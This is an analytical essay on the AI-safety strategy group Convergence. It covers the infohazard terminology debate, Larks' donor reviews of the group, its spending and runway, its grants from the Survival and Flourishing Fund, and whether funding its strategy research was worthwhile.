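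The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that people generally satisfy basic needs, such as food and safety, before they pursue higher ones, such as esteem. A commenter on the post had criticised this theory for ignoring exceptions, but then read Maslow's paper and found caveats that the popular version had lost. Maslow had presented the theory as somewhat speculative and in need of testing, and had acknowledged that people sometimes pursue higher needs before they have met all the lower ones.

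This fits the predictions about simplicity and perceived usefulness, but it does not show that selection was responsible. Perhaps careful and careless versions of Maslow's theory both circulated, and people preferred to repeat the careless ones. Or perhaps nearly everyone who summarised the theory dropped the caveats to save space, so the careful version would have faded even if people liked both equally. To find out, someone would have to trace the theory through old textbooks and count which versions later writers copied. If people drop caveats when they summarise a claim, an author can build the most important one into the claim itself, but if audiences prefer bold versions, choosing a different audience would help more.

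The harm in the Maslow case was also slight. The commenter had blamed Maslow for other people's omissions, and mentioned no worse result.

The post offers little evidence. Its best example is 80,000 Hours, which did report that its reputation had put people off, but the authors supplied most of the evolutionary explanation themselves. They described the AI story as partly hypothetical, and the cancer treatment is an illustration. The research they cited on political reasoning concerns why people hold beliefs that signal loyalty and does not show how ideas change as people copy them. They called many of their claims speculative and asked others to find out how often ideas evolve in each direction and how often this does harm. For now, the four directions are more useful as a checklist for someone about to publish than as a theory.

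### The argument over names

Earlier that February, the group had joined a debate about what to call these hazards. Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, noted that people used "infohazard" both in Bostrom's broad sense and for information that harms the person who knows it. Her example of the second was learning that Amazon would deliver a five-pound bag of her favourite sweets whenever she wanted. She proposed calling information of the second kind a "memetic hazard".

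Aird said in the comments that "memetic hazard" would better suit harm from ideas that spread and evolve, and that Convergence had been about to publish a post using it that way. Ray quickly switched to "cognitohazard", a term she took from the SCP Foundation, a fiction project. But another commenter, Will Bradshaw, objected that "memetic hazard" already had an established meaning, the one Ray had first used. He argued that if Convergence used the term for something else, two nearly identical names would refer to very different things, like the European Council and the Council of Europe. He also doubted that anyone needed a word covering both true and false harmful ideas, since most people already knew that falsehoods were bad.

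Bradshaw said that he and several others had objected to the term "meme hazard" in some draft posts. He did not say who wrote the drafts, but they were probably Convergence's, because he addressed his complaint to Aird and the group just after Aird said he was revising an earlier post that used the term. That post was most likely *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*, published in 2019 by Gómez Emilsson and Shovelain. The finished version thanks Bradshaw for comments on earlier drafts.

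Aird became less confident about taking over the term. He still wanted a name that suggested evolution, but found that "idea mutation hazard" left out selection and "idea selection hazard" left out mutation. Bradshaw suggested "communication hazard". The group eventually chose "memetic downside risks", which avoided the clash and made clear that the harm was unintended.

Wider confusion over the term continued. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, later argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* for reserving "infohazard" for information that people would personally rather not hear, such as a spoiler. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that is dangerous to society. Ray replied that her own term, "cognitohazard", had not caught on, that people in biodefence still sometimes used "infohazard" as Bostrom had, and that in her experience the narrow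 sense was quite uncommon. Much as one would expect from the group's post, some people had taken the word to mean its strangest special case, while others who needed it for their work had kept the original meaning.

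## Larks' assessments and the case for funding

Larks wrote his yearly reviews for donors choosing between many groups working on AI safety. He compared his role to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies so that investors can decide where to put their money. He roughly estimated each group's average cost-effectiveness by comparing the research it had published that year with what it had spent. He judged how urgently it needed money by its runway, the number of years it could keep going without new donations. He calculated this by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its planned budget for the next year.

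Larks counted papers and posts but not outreach, partly because papers and posts are easier to measure and partly because he thought AI safety would advance by persuading AI researchers with good technical work. Most of his information was public, though he also emailed the groups a few questions. He had worked in institutional investment and preferred to judge groups by their past results. He feared that backing whoever seemed brilliant would favour good talkers and the donor's friends. His approach put new groups at a disadvantage, but he thought that was right. In his view, the first money for a new group should come from people who know it well, and strangers should give later, when there is a record to check.

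Neither comparison shows what another donation would achieve. A group may have produced good work cheaply because its founders already had their best ideas or worked unpaid. In either case, the next $10,000 might buy little. Larks warned in 2018 that small groups often become less productive as they grow.

### What Larks said about Convergence

Larks' 2018 review gave Convergence two sentences. He described it as a group that aimed to do strategic work but was too new to have a track record, and he wished it well. He also mentioned that he had friends at most of the organisations he covered but not really at Convergence, so readers worried about bias should give Convergence extra weight, though he also knew less about it. His 2019 review had no section on Convergence, although the group had published its case for strategy research that year. He did not explain the omission.

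In 2020 Larks discussed three pieces, most fully the post that models preferences as vector fields. He liked its clear account of how preferences were represented, and found it less of a black box than machine learning. But he wanted more on whether the Helmholtz theorem gives the corrected preferences other desirable properties besides having no curl.

Larks summarised the other two pieces without judging their quality. In *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, Aird argued that people thinking about existential risks should consider valuable life of alien origin, though the definition technically excludes it. For *Memetic downside risks*, Larks noted the prediction that ideas become simpler as people retell them. The group had told him that another article on a similar subject might be more important, but he had not had time to read it.

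All three pieces came out between late January and late April 2020. Larks said more about Aird's May post on failures in technology forecasting, and was most convinced by its argument that earlier writers had cherry-picked their examples, but he did not count the post as Convergence's work.

Larks' research entry for 2021 reads, in full, "No relevant public research for 2021." That year he also warned readers to assume that he might have a conflict of interest with any group in the review. A conflict would probably have made little difference to this entry, because he had no research to assess.

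Larks' published opinion of the group's research consists of one favourable sentence and one request for more, both about the same post. This is weak evidence for or against the group. He did not discuss its map of possible futures or its large collection of questions for longtermists, so donors had to read those themselves to judge their quality.

### What the group cost

Larks recorded these figures:

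| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not given | $50,000 |
| 2020 | Not given | $13,000 (2020 review) or $14,000 (2021 review) |
| 2021 | About $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 2022 | $100,000 to $300,000 | Not given |

The two figures for 2020 probably differ because he wrote the first review before the year was over.

At the end of 2020 the group had about $37,000 in cash and pledges, enough to last about 1.2 years at the $30,000 it planned to spend in 2021. Larks called this estimate "a very naïve calculation". The result depends heavily on the budget used. The group spent only $10,000 in 2021, and at that rate $37,000 would have lasted 3.7 years. At the budgets it was considering for 2022, the same sum would have lasted between six weeks and four and a half months.

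Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of runway. The money could do good elsewhere in the meantime, and a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors of its value. Eighteen months at $30,000 a year is $45,000, so by this standard Convergence had room for about another $8,000.

On paper, Convergence spent about $13,000 in 2020. It published at least ten posts that year, so it spent an average of no more than about $1,300 on each. AI Impacts, a small group in Berkeley that studies questions such as when advanced AI may arrive, spent $300,000 in the same year, about 23 times as much.

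But $13,000 cannot have been the full cost of two people working full-time, since it comes to only $6,500 each even if none of it went to part-time staff or fees. The founders must have had other income. Spending at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, another small group that studies existential risk, gives a better idea of the real cost. The institute hired a second full-time employee in 2019 and spent $250,000 that year. If Convergence had spent the same amount, its ten posts would have cost $25,000 each.

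Larks wrote in 2021 that paying charity staff far below the market rate is much like making them donate to their employer. If so, Convergence's founders were probably its largest donors in 2020. Another donor could not count on buying more of the same work at $1,300 a post, because the founders had limited free time and anyone they hired would need a salary.

### Where the grants went

The traceable grants from 2019 and 2020 were for a project that Convergence hosted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the review of grant applications for donors such as the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $50,000 for Modeling Cooperation, evidently the team that modelled competition between AI developers, with Convergence as the charity that would receive the money. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020)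 lists $74,000 from Tallinn for the same team, also through Convergence. Neither list includes a grant for Convergence's own research.

Each of the fund's reviewers estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, given the money it would already be getting. Each donor then decides how far to defer to each reviewer, and a spreadsheet combines these judgements into suggested grants, which the donors can adjust. The process favours applicants that at least one reviewer is excited about, but any reviewer can keep a grant off the public list. A listed grant therefore suggests that at least one reviewer was keen and none used a veto. We can infer much less from the absence of a grant, because Convergence may never have applied for one.

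The first of these grants may explain Larks' figures for 2020. If Convergence received the $50,000 early that year and spent $13,000, it would have had $37,000 left, exactly the reserve he recorded. The match could be a coincidence, but if not, some or all of that money belonged to Modeling Cooperation, and the founders' posts may have cost the nonprofit almost nothing. The 2020 tax return fits either explanation because it does not show whose work the money paid for.

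The group's first grant, from 2018, has not been traced, and Larks did not name the donor or the amount. It cannot have come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which got its first money in 2019. Larks also did not name the source of the "substantial" funding of 2021. It may have been a reported $103,000 for "Convergence: Project AI Clarity" in the fund's first round of that year, but this is unconfirmed. That sum would have covered a year at the lowest budget planned for 2022, or about four months at the highest.

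The group was still raising money in 2026, a year after it warned that its funding would run out. In its main round that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $35,000 from Tallinn for Convergence itself and $108,000, nearly all from Dustin Moskovitz, for Modeling Cooperation. Convergence's own share was about 0.055% of the $63.64 million the fund expected the round to distribute.

### Larks' doubts about strategy research

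Larks was cautious about strategy research in general. He thought AI safety would succeed by finding interesting problems and solving them, since both would attract new researchers, and he deliberately left strategy research out of this model. In 2018 he wrote that he had found strategy pieces helpful in earlier years but that fewer now changed his views. From 2019 he wrote that many added little. He made an exception for technical strategy, such as which approach to aligning AI is more promising.

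This resembles Max Daniel's objection that strategy research had already made most of the discoveries it could reliably make. A second well-read observer shared this impression, which gives Daniel's view some support, although neither of them measured anything.

Larks also suspected that people already interested in AI safety would write strategy pieces even without funding. If so, donors who fund such work are mostly paying for pieces that would have been written anyway. Convergence's record partly fits this, since its founders wrote on very little money. But the posts largely stopped after Aird left, so a donor might have made a large difference by paying someone to write.

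Alex Flint, one of the reviewers in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2019 round, wrote an essay in response to Larks' 2020 review, agreeing that strategy research seldom advances people's understanding. When a commenter objected that such research can give a bird's-eye view of the field, Flint replied that he considered strategy research important, but that most of the write-ups he read taught him little. He thought doing it well was "just ultra difficult", and that some of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early work had succeeded.

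If Flint was right, a few pieces provide most of the value, and a donor is paying for a small chance of something very useful. Suppose one strategy piece in 50 is worth $1 million to the field and the rest are worth nothing. The average piece is then worth $20,000, but a group that publishes ten has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of producing no valuable ones. So even a group that deserved its funding would usually have an unimpressive record. With these invented numbers, Convergence's posts were well worth funding at $1,300 each but not at $25,000, so it matters a lot who was really paying for them.

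Flint also thought that weak research does some harm, because most people struggle to do deep work when a lot of other material distracts them. A commenter doubted this and reported that one researcher hardly read other people's work. Ten forum posts can't have distracted anyone much, but the concern applies to the whole field, and if Flint was right, the distraction would lower the value of an average piece of research.

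### Work that donors could not read

Donors could not assess whatever research the founders did in 2021. Larks had considered this problem in 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results private. If donors refuse to fund secret work, researchers may publish dangerous ideas to get funding, but if donors accept secrecy, they cannot tell valuable research from failure, self-deception or idleness.

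Larks suggested that one solution was for major donors to read the work in private and vouch for it to everyone else. He knew of no such arrangement at MIRI, and he stopped donating to it that year after many years of support.

Donors had less reason to trust Convergence in 2021 than MIRI in 2018. Larks had long admired MIRI's published research, but he had reviewed only three posts by Convergence. He also gave no indication that Convergence was withholding anything because it was dangerous, and the group may not have finished anything that year. Whoever provided the new funding may have seen drafts, and their decision counts somewhat in the group's favour, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing who they were and why they gave.

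### Whether a donor should have given

In 2020 Larks planned to donate to three organisations, and Convergence was not one of them. He chose the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical research centre at Berkeley, because he thought it could make good use of more money. The other two were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides practical support to university research groups, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which finds small projects that individual donors would struggle to find themselves. Convergence was not actively seeking donations in 2020 or 2021, so its absence from his list was not a rejection.

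A supporter of the group could argue that a small amount of good strategy research can improve how large sums are spent. Larks estimated that the foundation Open Philanthropy, probably the largest funder in the field, spent about $19 million on AI in 2020. If Convergence had made that money 0.16% more effective, the gain would have been worth the group's entire planned budget for 2021. Few other groups were working on the general question of how to choose between ways of reducing existential risk. Convergence was also small enough that a few thousand dollars would have made a noticeable difference.

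This calculation shows how little the research had to achieve, but not whether it achieved that much. Anyone who writes about priorities could make the same calculation, and Larks mentioned no funder who had redirected money because of the group's posts. Some of the group's advice may also have been wrong, and following it would have led funders to spend their money less well.

The plans for 2022 made the group harder to justify on cost. Its budget would be 10 to 30 times its 2021 spending, and Aird had left. New salaries might have restored its output by giving staff time to write, but nobody outside the group could yet judge how good the new staff would be.

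A donor who had read the 2020 posts and found them useful could reasonably have given a few thousand dollars that December, preferably to pay someone to finish and publish more. A year later, a donor who knew only the public record had little reason to contribute to a much larger budget. Someone who had worked with the founders or read their drafts might reasonably have decided otherwise. By Larks' reasoning, such people were the right ones to fund a group with such a short record.
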